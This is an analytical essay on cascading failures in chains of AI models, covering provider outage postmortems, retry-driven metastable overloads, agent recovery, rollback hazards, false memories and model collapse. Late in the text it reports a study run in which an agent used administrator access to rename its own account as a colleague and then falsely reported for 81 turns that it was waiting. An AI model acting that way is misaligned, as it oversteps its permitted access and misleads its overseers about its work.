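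Using more diverse models can increase shared errors if those models are less accurate. If two models each have an error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For two models with 5% error rates and a correlation of 0.6, this is 3.1%. For two models with 30% error rates and a correlation of 0.2, it is 13.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also makes the point that a lower correlation does not necessarily mean fewer shared errors.

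Replacing strong models with weaker ones can sometimes make a panel more accurate. Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the strongest members of five- and seven-model panels with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the removed models had largely duplicated each other. But a search for good panels tends to overstate how well they will do on new questions, so gains this small could easily disappear.

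Shared designs can also make faults easier to find and repair. In the missile experiment, one test with three points forming an obtuse triangle could have exposed the circle mistake in every program that contained it, since the two circles differ for such a triangle. Finding 18 unrelated mistakes might have taken 18 tests. Similarly, if two checkers misread the same exclusion clause, the insurer can rewrite the clause once for both.

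But a shared repair can spread a new mistake just as widely. When the satellite team corrected the common definitions, it misread two codes. The checks it had added to prevent a recurrence missed the error, and only a line-by-line reading of the original documentation revealed it. Shared standards therefore work best when somebody checks them against the original source, which neither of the two programs did.

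### Droughts and coinciding stresses

The long drought at the end of the Bronze Age is the closest counterpart to a shared blind spot. Suppose three kingdoms each lose one harvest in ten and can feed each other as long as one of them has grain. If their bad years are independent, all three harvests fail in the same year about once in 1,000 years. If three tenths of each kingdom's bad years come from regional droughts that hit all three, this happens about once in 33 years. The calculation is the same as for the three checkers.

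Cutting trade would not have brought rain, and it would have stopped any relief from places with spare grain. Differences in farming, such as Egypt's hardier cattle and dry-land grain, offered more protection.

A shared weakness is only part of what Homer-Dixon called synchronous failure, which requires several stresses that do more damage together than separately. The studies of correlated errors don't test for this because they examine one kind of difficulty at a time. In the claims chain, two such stresses could be a batch of unusual policies and a surge of ordinary claims. If the surge makes the insurer skip the human review that normally catches misread policies, the two stresses should do extra damage when they coincide.

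The timing of the damage also differs. A drought ruins harvests across a region in the same season, so everyone can see that the problem is shared. Two models that mishandle the same clause fail only when that clause comes up, which may be in March at one insurer and in October at another. Neither firm has much reason to suspect that the overpayments share a cause.

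## What incident records show about outages and repair

Customers notice within minutes when a large supplier goes down, whereas two insurers may never learn that their overpayments have a common cause. The supplier often publishes a report afterwards, with times to the minute. These reports show the order of the failures, which archaeologists can rarely establish for the Bronze Age, and how long each part took to recover. However, the suppliers write the reports themselves, and most cover service failures.

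### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides its data centres into regions. Shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, programs in its northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines.

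A program called the Planner draws up lists of these addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, install them. The fault required an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the installed one, then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally installed its own list over the newer one. Its check was out of date by then.
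4. The second Enactor deleted that list because it was so old, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses at all.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from installing a correct list, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS runs three Enactors so that the system keeps working if one is lost, but this fault came from two working Enactors interfering with each other.

The rest of the outage unfolded as follows, in Pacific time:

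| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the cause |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes revive some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the record, but the system that manages physical servers gets stuck |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting parts of the server manager |
| 5:28 AM | The server manager recovers, and a backlog of network settings begins to move |
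| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects trouble with load balancers, which share traffic among machines |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of load balancers |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | Customers can start new machines normally |
| 2:20 PM | The official end of the outage |
| 4:05 AM, 21 October | Staff restore the last damaged clusters of Redshift, a data analysis service |

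The AWS outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, but the original fault was repaired after 2 hours and 37 minutes, so more than four fifths of the outage came after the repair. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, puts the total at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

### Why the repair did not end the outage

The server manager must renew its lease on each physical server every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the first fault. Customers' existing machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

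When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the manager, which emptied its queues.

By then a large backlog of network settings had built up. New machines started without a working connection, and the load balancers' health checks tested them too early. The checks failed, passed and failed again, so the system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. This slowed the checks further, until the system began taking whole groups of load balancers out of service.

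The load balancer case is nearly a direct test of Renfrew's prediction about stopping a harmful response. Engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 AM, and AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors. Network settings didn't return to normal speed for another hour, so the stress was still present when the harm stopped.

The outage also supports Rappaport's idea of hypercoherence. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region of the world could not run queries with one type of login, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. Customers whose accounts were stored in their own database were not affected.

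AWS's support centre failed in a different way. It switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because an account-information system returned invalid answers. The centre was designed to bypass that system if it stopped responding, and this safeguard against service failures did not protect it from a content failure.

### Outages that keep themselves going

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for metastable failures, which are outages that feedback sustains after the trigger has gone. AWS's server manager was in this state from 2:25 AM until engineers intervened. The later backlog of network settings is a less clear case, because if the queue was shrinking, even slowly, the system was already recovering.

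Repeated requests are a common source of the feedback. Suppose provider B's summariser can process 100 requests a minute, and the insurer sends it 60. The insurer's software waits one minute for each summary, repeats the request once if nothing arrives, and gives up after another minute. The summariser takes requests in order and can't tell which ones the insurer has abandoned. It then stops for five minutes:

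1. In the first minute, 60 requests pile up. In each of the next four, 60 new requests and 60 repeats arrive. The queue reaches 540.
2. The summariser restarts at full speed. A new request now waits 5.4 minutes, so the insurer has given up by the time the summary is ready.
3. Every claim therefore generates two requests, or 120 a minute. The summariser can process only 100, so the queue grows by 20 a minute.
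4. After an hour, the queue holds 1,740 requests. The summariser has been fully busy all that time and has not delivered one summary in time.

Without repeats, the queue would have held 300 requests at the restart. With spare capacity for 40 a minute, the summariser would have cleared it in seven and a half minutes.

The overload sustains itself when N(1 + k) > C, where N is the normal number of requests a minute, k is the number of repeats allowed and C is the capacity. In the example, this happens above 50 requests a minute. Between 50 and 100, the summariser can either run normally or stay overloaded, depending on what happened earlier. Renfrew's catastrophe model has the same property.

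The insurer can break the loop by turning off repeats, or the provider can do so by emptying the queue. Longer, randomised waits solved the overload that Pandey and Singh encountered, but they would not be enough here, because each claim would still generate two requests. Repeats are meant to make the chain more reliable, but if three were allowed, the overload could sustain itself at much lower traffic, anything above 25 requests a minute.

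Metastable failures occur in organisations of all sizes. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 cases found by searching public incident reports. Because the researchers were looking for such failures, the cases show that the problem is widespread but can't be used to estimate what share of outages it explains.

Engineers can predict these failures to some extent. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model to determine whether a system has an overloaded state it can get stuck in. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and imitation services to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Such models can include only the feedback that an engineer thinks to put in. Bronson and colleagues regarded protection against unknown metastable failures as an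 open problem, and four years later AWS had no recovery procedure for its stuck server manager.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network carries and filters traffic between many websites and their visitors. It failed on 18 November 2025 because of an oversized file used by a machine learning model that estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot. A change to database permissions had made a query return duplicate entries, which pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software detected the problem but crashed because it had no instructions for handling it.

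A check at a handoff therefore needs something to fall back on when it rejects an input. Cloudflare eventually repaired the outage by reinstalling an earlier, correct version of the file, which the software could in principle have kept using all along.

The same bad file caused a service failure in the newer version of the software and a content failure in the older one. Visitors to sites on the newer version saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots could have turned away real people.

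An automated test at Cloudflare detected trouble three minutes after the first errors, but engineers took about two hours to become confident of the cause. The database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, which ran on separate equipment, also went down by coincidence, and the two failures together made some engineers suspect an attack.

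The main repair came at 14:30 UTC. Customers then rushed to log in. The backlog and repeated attempts overwhelmed the control panel from 14:40 until about 15:30, when engineers added capacity. All services were back by 17:06.

ChatGPT had access problems for about three hours that day. OpenAI attributed them to a third-party provider in status notes reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in ChatGPT* (2025). The timing suggests the provider was Cloudflare, since OpenAI reported a fix 19 minutes after Cloudflare's main repair. An outage at such a provider can prevent users from reaching a model that is still working.

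### A month of worse answers from Claude

Anthropic's models kept answering in August 2025, but some of the answers got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how servers shared traffic.
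- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into computer code.
- A software update in the same week exposed a hidden bug that sometimes made a model discard its most probable next word. An earlier workaround had concealed the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

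Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Detection therefore took roughly 10,000 times as long as the three minutes Cloudflare's automated test had needed. The complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

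Anthropic fixed the bug that produced Thai and Chinese characters after eight days and deployed a fix for misrouted requests after 30 days. Strange characters are easier to recognise than a slightly worse answer, which may explain part of the difference. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so even if only a small share of all requests were misrouted, they could include most of one user's work. If provider A had such a bug, the insurer might find a run of bad extractions in one batch and none in the next.

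*Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to three separate product changes, one of which was a single line in the model's standing instructions.

### Repeated requests at OpenAI

OpenAI's outage of 3 February 2026 is the best documented at an AI provider that year. It began at 12:12 PM Pacific time with a configuration change that had passed internal tests. OpenAI reports that the change caused login failures, which users' software met with repeated retries. The retries overloaded other services and slowed the system that distributes configurations. Most regions recovered within 51 minutes, after engineers disabled the change, but one took nearly three hours because the correction was slow to reach it.

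The outage of 20 April is a clearer example of metastable failure. A temporary fault in a supporting system left the login service short of capacity. OpenAI says that repeated requests, along with the way the system stored and routed them, amplified the overload and prevented a normal recovery. Engineers cut the load, moved traffic elsewhere and stored login results for longer. Service returned fully after about 102 minutes. OpenAI does not say when the first fault ended, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the outage the feedback caused.

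OpenAI knew about this danger before April. After the February outage, it had promised safeguards to stop repeated requests from amplifying a partial failure. A week later, when one group of models ran short of capacity, OpenAI turned off some repeats as part of the repair. After April it again promised to handle repeats better, which suggests that fixing one path through a large system doesn't protect the others.

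Automatic systems interfered with recovery from two outages in July. On 23 July, a supplier's network maintenance cut off a region. OpenAI reports that the supplier's automatic attack protection began dropping traffic after service had started to recover, and that the disruption lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes in total. Two days later, engineers removed a faulty configuration and restored service, but OpenAI says the deployment system reinstalled the same configuration about an hour and a half later because of an undetected bug. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days.

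When a shared dependency fails, the symptoms can also look unrelated. On 2 June, OpenAI traced slow answers in one product, false usage-limit messages in another and failed logins in a third to one configuration change. A customer who used only one of these products could easily have misjudged the cause.

### Four incidents compared

The times below run from the start of each incident.

| Incident | Trigger | Path | Time to detect | Time to repair | What stayed damaged |
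|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Two programs left an address record empty | Database, server manager, network settings, load balancers | 50 minutes to find the cause | 2 h 37 min for the record, 14 h 32 min for most services | Some Redshift clusters until the next day, and missing call-centre data that AWS promised to restore by 28 October |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A permission change produced an oversized file | Bot detection, traffic software, websites and logins | 3 minutes, and about 2 hours to find the cause | About 3 h for most traffic, 5 h 38 min for everything | No lasting damage reported |
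| Anthropic, August–September 2025 | A routing bug, then two faulty updates | Servers, answers, users' work | About 3 weeks | 30 days for the first routing fix, 42 for its own platform | Answers and code already delivered |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A configuration change | Logins, repeated requests, distribution of configurations | Not published | 51 minutes in most regions, 2 h 53 min in the last | No lasting damage reported |

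The three service failures support the comparison with Renfrew's loops of decline, since attempts to recover added to the load in each. They are weaker evidence about deployment chains, because they spread through databases, logins and networks, and none depended on errors passing from one language model to another. The Anthropic case did involve false or degraded content, but the report traces the fault only as far as the user. If a user's software passed a bad answer to another model, the damage would appear in someone else's records.

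### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government found "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, although many people suspected a connection.

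The known causes of the outages differ. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) traces the grounding of flights to a newly installed router at a small radar facility in Arkansas, although investigators did not yet know whether the equipment was faulty. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed a "latent bug" and an unlucky combination of events.

AI seems to have contributed indirectly to at least one outage, that of the NSA's classified network. AI tools were finding security flaws faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to patch them before attackers could use them. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers that such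 patching caused some of that week's outages. The evidence about the banks is weaker because that report relied on three anonymous sources, as *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) points out.

Hurried patches could plausibly cause more outages. Nadella said that Microsoft now had to release fixes almost immediately and could not test them as carefully as before. The reporter Dustin Volz added that companies once installed patches on weekend nights but now install them midweek, when a mistake affects more people.

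If patching caused several of the outages, they had a common cause and were not a cascade. To test this, investigators could count how many urgent patches were followed by outages and how many caused no trouble. Until then, the incident with Cloudflare's status page is a reason for caution, because two unrelated failures on one morning misled engineers who had far more information than the public.

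### Fewer people to make repairs

A larger cascade would become more likely if essential services and AI came to depend on each other. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that this mutual dependence is already developing in the United States. AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, transport and communications, while the data centres that run it need electricity, water and telecommunications. The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since.

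In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, the power grid and its servers depended on each other in this way. Whether AI and the grid would behave the same way depends on how many power stations can run without AI and how long data centres can run on their own generators. Pendleton and colleagues identify a dangerous direction of development, but two-way dependence does not by itself show that a cascade is likely.

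They also warn that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They want safeguards in place soon, before changing the systems becomes too expensive. The incident reports give some support to the warning about intervention, since people at AWS had to repair the address record, restart the server manager and switch off the automatic removal of load balancers.

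AI may soon do some of that work. The software engineer Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents respond to outages first and call a human only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but predicts that there will eventually be a serious failure in which agents try to repair a complex fault and make it worse. Engineers would join late, have to understand both the fault and the agents' changes, and might even have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

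Hochstein describes no incident in which an AI agent made an outage worse. But simpler automatic systems, such as AWS's health checks and OpenAI's deployment system, have already done so. An agent might do better than these because it could notice that its repairs were failing. It would also be harder to predict, and engineers would need a way to stop it that was as reliable as the switch AWS used at 9:36 AM.

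AI responders would also need to work during the outage. AWS's engineers had to restore some of their own repair tools before they could make further progress, and many Cloudflare customers could not log in to the control panel for their sites. If the insurer used an agent running on provider C to handle outages, it would lose the agent whenever provider C went down.

### What the public record leaves out

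Suppliers choose what to publish about their outages and may disclose very little. AWS promises a public report only when an issue has a broad and significant effect on customers. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) gives a three-sentence explanation of an outage that lasted into a second day, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) closes another incident without giving a cause.

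The reported length of an outage can depend on who measures it and what they measure. Cloudflare's first report shows about three hours between the first errors and the main repair. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) said the same failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It also mentioned a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

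The lack of near misses is a more serious gap. Suppose ten published reports each describe a brief fault that repeated requests turned into a long outage. If there were 20 brief faults, half of them became long outages. If there were 10,000, only one in 1,000 did. The reports would look the same in both cases, so they can't show how dangerous repeated requests usually are. Collections of famous collapses have the same weakness.

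Incident records may omit content failures even when they do harm. Anthropic eventually recognised its problem because many people used the same models and complained. An insurer's private chain does not have that many users, and an insurer that discovers an error has little reason to publish it. The records therefore cannot show whether content failures are rarer than outages.

No public record confirms a cascade that spread through chains of AI models and disrupted a whole society. That is only weak evidence that such cascades can't happen, because Reid and colleagues found that few organisations had deliberately connected agents by mid-2026, and companies don't normally publish what one model passes to another. To confirm a cascade, investigators would have to use logs to trace a false claim from its first handoff to wrong decisions at several organisations, then rerun the same cases without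 the claim and get the right decisions.

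## What AI chains recover from quickly, slowly or not at all

Engineers ended most of the outages in the incident records within a day, while the eastern Mediterranean took about four centuries to rebuild its trade after 1200 BC. This difference raises a general objection to comparing AI chains with societies. If slow recovery did much of the damage in past collapses, and AI components don't recover slowly, the comparison may fail on its most important point, the speed of recovery.

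The claim that AI components lack slow recovery can mean that someone outside can restart a component, or return it to an earlier version, in minutes, which makes an AI chain safer than a society. It can also mean that a component left alone may never recover from an error, which makes the chain less safe. Both are true when the insurer's extractor restarts in a minute but the amounts it misread stay in the database.

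### How often agents correct themselves

The recovery rates that Xie and colleagues fitted were mostly close to zero, which suggests that agents seldom drop a false claim unprompted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for recovery in the logs of 95 failed runs by groups of agents. An AI model read each log in full and recorded where the first fatal error entered and what happened to it. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but none of these responses fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the trouble came back in another form.

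These figures make agents look worse than they are, because every run in the sample failed. If agents had removed the error, the run would often have succeeded and been left out. Even the failed runs include some successful repairs. In 11 of them, Wang and colleagues traced the failure to a later step than the one human readers had blamed, in most cases because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed for another reason.

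Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, studied agents that move between rooms and handle objects in a simulated indoor environment. The agents recovered quickly from a false picture of their situation, although they often lost a correct one too. One likely reason for the quick recovery is that they could see the results of their actions. An agent that expects a cup in a drawer finds out whether it is there when it opens the drawer. The assessor in the claims chain gets no such correction because it never sees the real invoice.

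### How long the harm lasts

Fast repair shortens the harm from a service failure, whereas a kingdom that lost its harvest had to wait for the next one. Suppose provider B is down for two hours, 60 claims arrive each hour and the insurer's chain can process 100 an hour. The chain clears the backlog of 120 claims within three hours of the restart, and policyholders wait part of a day for their money.

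The harm from a content failure depends much more on how soon someone notices it than on how quickly it is repaired. Suppose an update makes the extractor misread 1% of invoices and the insurer notices after three weeks, about as long as Anthropic took to start investigating its degraded models. By then 30,240 claims have gone through and about 302 are wrong. Noticing a day earlier would prevent about 14 errors, while cutting the repair time from an hour to a minute would prevent less than one.

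Automatic recovery can also turn a service failure into a content failure. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so an operator who looked only at the output would have seen a finished task. Earlier researchers had blamed most of these failures on other agents, usually the one that searched the web.

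### Time to adapt, and who learns

In some collapses, slow recovery gave people time to reorganise, as when Greeks eventually adopted a simpler script. Restarting a chain of AI models gives no such chance to reorganise, because it restores the earlier setup, including the weakness that caused the failure.

The restarted model has not learned anything either. Its weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour) are unchanged, so it will probably misread the same invoice in the same way unless somebody changes its instructions or the material it receives. *AgentRewind* (2026) offers a partial remedy for single agents. It returns an agent and its working environment to a checkpoint (a saved copy of their earlier state) but keeps a record of what the failed attempts revealed, which the rollback would otherwise erase.

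When a chain fails, engineers do most of the learning, after the service is back. This can take months, as OpenAI's recurring trouble with repeated requests shows. Some people who need the lesson may also miss it. Greek villagers who lost their palace knew they had to live differently, but an insurer may never hear about a fault its provider has repaired, and its policyholders are even less likely to.

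*Resilience* (2026) recommends slowing breakdowns in systems in general, because a longer breakdown leaves more time to prevent the worst outcome and begin recovery. The insurer could do this by holding large payments overnight for checking, but it would lose some of the speed for which it bought the models.

### Whether recovery slows before a failure

Scheffer and colleagues found signs of slowing recovery before most of the Pueblo transformations. Systems that normally recover in a fraction of a second can show the same warning sign. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They gradually strengthened the force that tips the pole over, ran 100 simulations at each level, and measured autocorrelation in the controller's corrections over windows of about a third of a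 second.

| Tipping force (normal = 1) | Average error in the pole's angle, in radians | Median autocorrelation | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 0.544 | Not meaningful after the fall | 98% |

The pole was at least as steady at twice the normal force as at half, so its angle gave no sign of trouble, but the autocorrelation had already risen. Flights of a real drone with increasingly damaged propellers supported the result. But the warning depends on a gradual approach to instability, so van Beers and colleagues do not expect it before a sudden, catastrophic fault. The empty address record at AWS was a fault of that kind.

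No published study appears to have measured recovery slowing in a deployment chain before the chain failed. The closest measurement comes from *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in shared factories, traded or stole resources, and dropped out when they could no longer feed themselves. The researchers weakened one value, such as benevolence, in about half of the agents, then used the population curves to estimate how many agents each community could lose before it headed for collapse.

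| Community | Distance from the tipping point, in agents | Autocorrelation of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Weakened interest in power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Unchanged | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Weakened respect for tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The communities closest to collapse have the highest autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. But both columns come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, and the first three autocorrelations are very close together. The table also compares separate communities, whereas a useful alarm would have to detect a change within one community early enough to act.

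Attempts to predict the failure of individual agents have had mixed results. Song and Cai calculated a measure of strain from agents' early behaviour in customer-service tasks and used it to predict later mistakes. It scored 0.616, where 0.5 is guessing, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. In a puzzle where the researchers injected the strain themselves, the measure scored 0.979. A signal that works very well in a controlled test can therefore be of little use when trouble arises naturally. *Below the Surface* (2026) warns that early-warning indicators in general often raise false alarms and fail on real data.

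Song and Cai's earlier study, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), found a more specific sign. Agents had to keep track of rooms, containers and objects while solving a puzzle. One model solved every puzzle of the smallest size and none that were at least four times as large. Near the point where success dropped, in 71% to 78% of collapsed runs across three types of task, the agent lost track of the true situation before it took its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier.

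Two steps might be enough for a program to stop the agent. But the program would need to know the true situation, which is available in a simulator but often missing from an insurer's files. The analysis also covers only runs that collapsed, so it can't show how often an agent loses track and then recovers. The Pueblo study has the same gap.

Theory suggests that testers should look for slower recovery in groups of agents. In the mathematical model in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), disagreement takes longer to fade as the coupling between parts of a coordinated system approaches a critical strength. The claims chain should give a similar warning of overload, because even a small backlog takes longer to clear as added checks use up spare capacity. An insurer that timed how long small backlogs took to clear would know about the lost capacity before a storm brought hundreds of extra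 claims.

False content gives no warning of this type. A wrong amount that nobody removes stays in the database whether the chain is healthy or close to failure, so there is no change in recovery speed to detect. The insurer can still plant wrong amounts and count how many its checks detect, a test that doesn't depend on the theory of tipping points.

### What a rollback leaves behind

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made in the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting off its later part. Actions that change nothing outside, such as looking up a policy, never need undoing. Outside changes are harder to undo than context, and some have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one.

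Even a complete rollback of the agent may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, they attributed the failure to the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it. The remaining four had errors in shared records, which restoring one agent would not correct. Nobody reran the tasks to confirm these judgements, and almost all the runs took place in closed test environments without lasting effects on other systems.

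Wang and colleagues also describe a run with such effects in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would end the waiting, but the company's user directory would still contain the renamed account.

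A rollback can cause new damage when an agent handles money. *ACRFence* (2026) explains how an agent can pay twice:

1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent writes a request with a reference number, and the bank makes the transfer.
2. The agent crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
3. The restored agent has no record of the payment. It writes the request again and makes up a different reference number.
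4. The bank uses reference numbers to recognise repeated requests. It treats the new number as a new transaction and pays again.

Ordinary software avoids this by repeating exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may change it. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an outside action will happen only once. The insurer could protect its payer by having a simple program derive the reference from the claim number, so a repeated payment always has the same reference as the first.

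### False memories

Many agents now store notes between tasks, such as a customer's preferences or a method that worked before, and these notes survive a restart. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and recorded which operations each work covered. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information, 200 covered writing it, and only 66 covered deleting it. Only 27 offered any form of rollback.

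The 27 research works cover three different abilities: restoring an earlier note, undoing a half-finished task, and reversing an action in the outside world. The last is the rarest. These counts show where researchers have put their effort, not how many commercial products can undo a mistake or how long a false memory lasts in practice.

A false note is hard to remove completely because agents also store what they have derived from it. Suppose the assessor reads several inflated amounts and stores a note that repairing a water-damaged kitchen costs about $18,000. At the end of the week it summarizes its notes, and from the summary it forms a rule that kitchen claims under $20,000 need no query. If an engineer deletes the note, the summary and the rule remain. Ding and colleagues found this weakness in both main approaches to forgetting that they discuss. Some systems gradually give old notes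 less weight, but the right search can still retrieve them. Others let a user delete a note but do not delete its copies or the summaries that drew on it.

A false memory planted during an ordinary conversation may also have no effect on decisions until weeks later, when the logs of that conversation are gone. To undo the damage, the insurer would need to know which notes the assessor had used for each decision. Few of the surveyed systems keep that record, and the record-keeping has to start before the error occurs.

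### Training on the output of earlier models

False content lasts longer still when it enters the training data for new models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the generation before, and the output became less accurate and less varied. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the decline was much smaller.

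Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 0.2% of insurance claims involve a burst boiler, and a developer trains each new model on 1,000 examples written by the last one. The chance that the sample contains no boiler claim is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. If the next model reproduces only what was in its sample, neither it nor its successors will ever write a boiler claim. If 100 of the 1,000 examples in each round are real claims, boiler claims can return, but slowly, with an 18% chance in each round and an average wait of five or six rounds.

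The early experiments replaced most or all of the data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers normally keep their old data and add to it. They showed that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the squared error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. After ten generations, it is ten times as large. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total at generation n, and it adds 1/n² as much squared error as the first generation did. The total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

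Truong and Truong (2025) are more pessimistic in *Entropy Collapse*. In their model, each generation learns from its predecessor's output plus a share β of outside data. The predecessor writes at a temperature T, and the lower this setting is, the more strongly a model favours its most probable words. Variety collapses once T falls below 1 − β, which is 0.9 if a tenth of the data comes from outside. When they tested this on a very small language model with a vocabulary of 50 items, variety collapsed abruptly and did not return immediately when they reversed the setting.

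Truong and Truong's equations imply that such a collapse gives advance warning, although they also conclude that it gives none. Each generation multiplies a small departure from full variety by (1 − β)/T. With β at 10%, a departure shrinks to a tenth of its size in about three generations when T is 1.8, in 22 when T is 1, and in more than 200 when T is 0.91. This slowing of recovery as T falls is a warning sign known as critical slowing down. It would be of little practical use, because each reading requires training a new model and developers would never train enough of them to see the trend. Their mathematical model is also highly simplified, with outside data that contains every word in equal proportion, unlike real text.

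A developer who has kept the weights of an earlier model can return to it in minutes, but restoring the data takes much longer if model output is already mixed, unlabeled, with human records. The insurer would have this problem if it trained a future extractor on amounts from its own database, including those the present extractor misread.

### Loss of human skill

People may have to take over when a chain fails, but they can lose the ability to do its work. Pendleton and colleagues warn that replacing workers leaves fewer chances to intervene. Skill can decline even among people who keep their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study included only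 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth.

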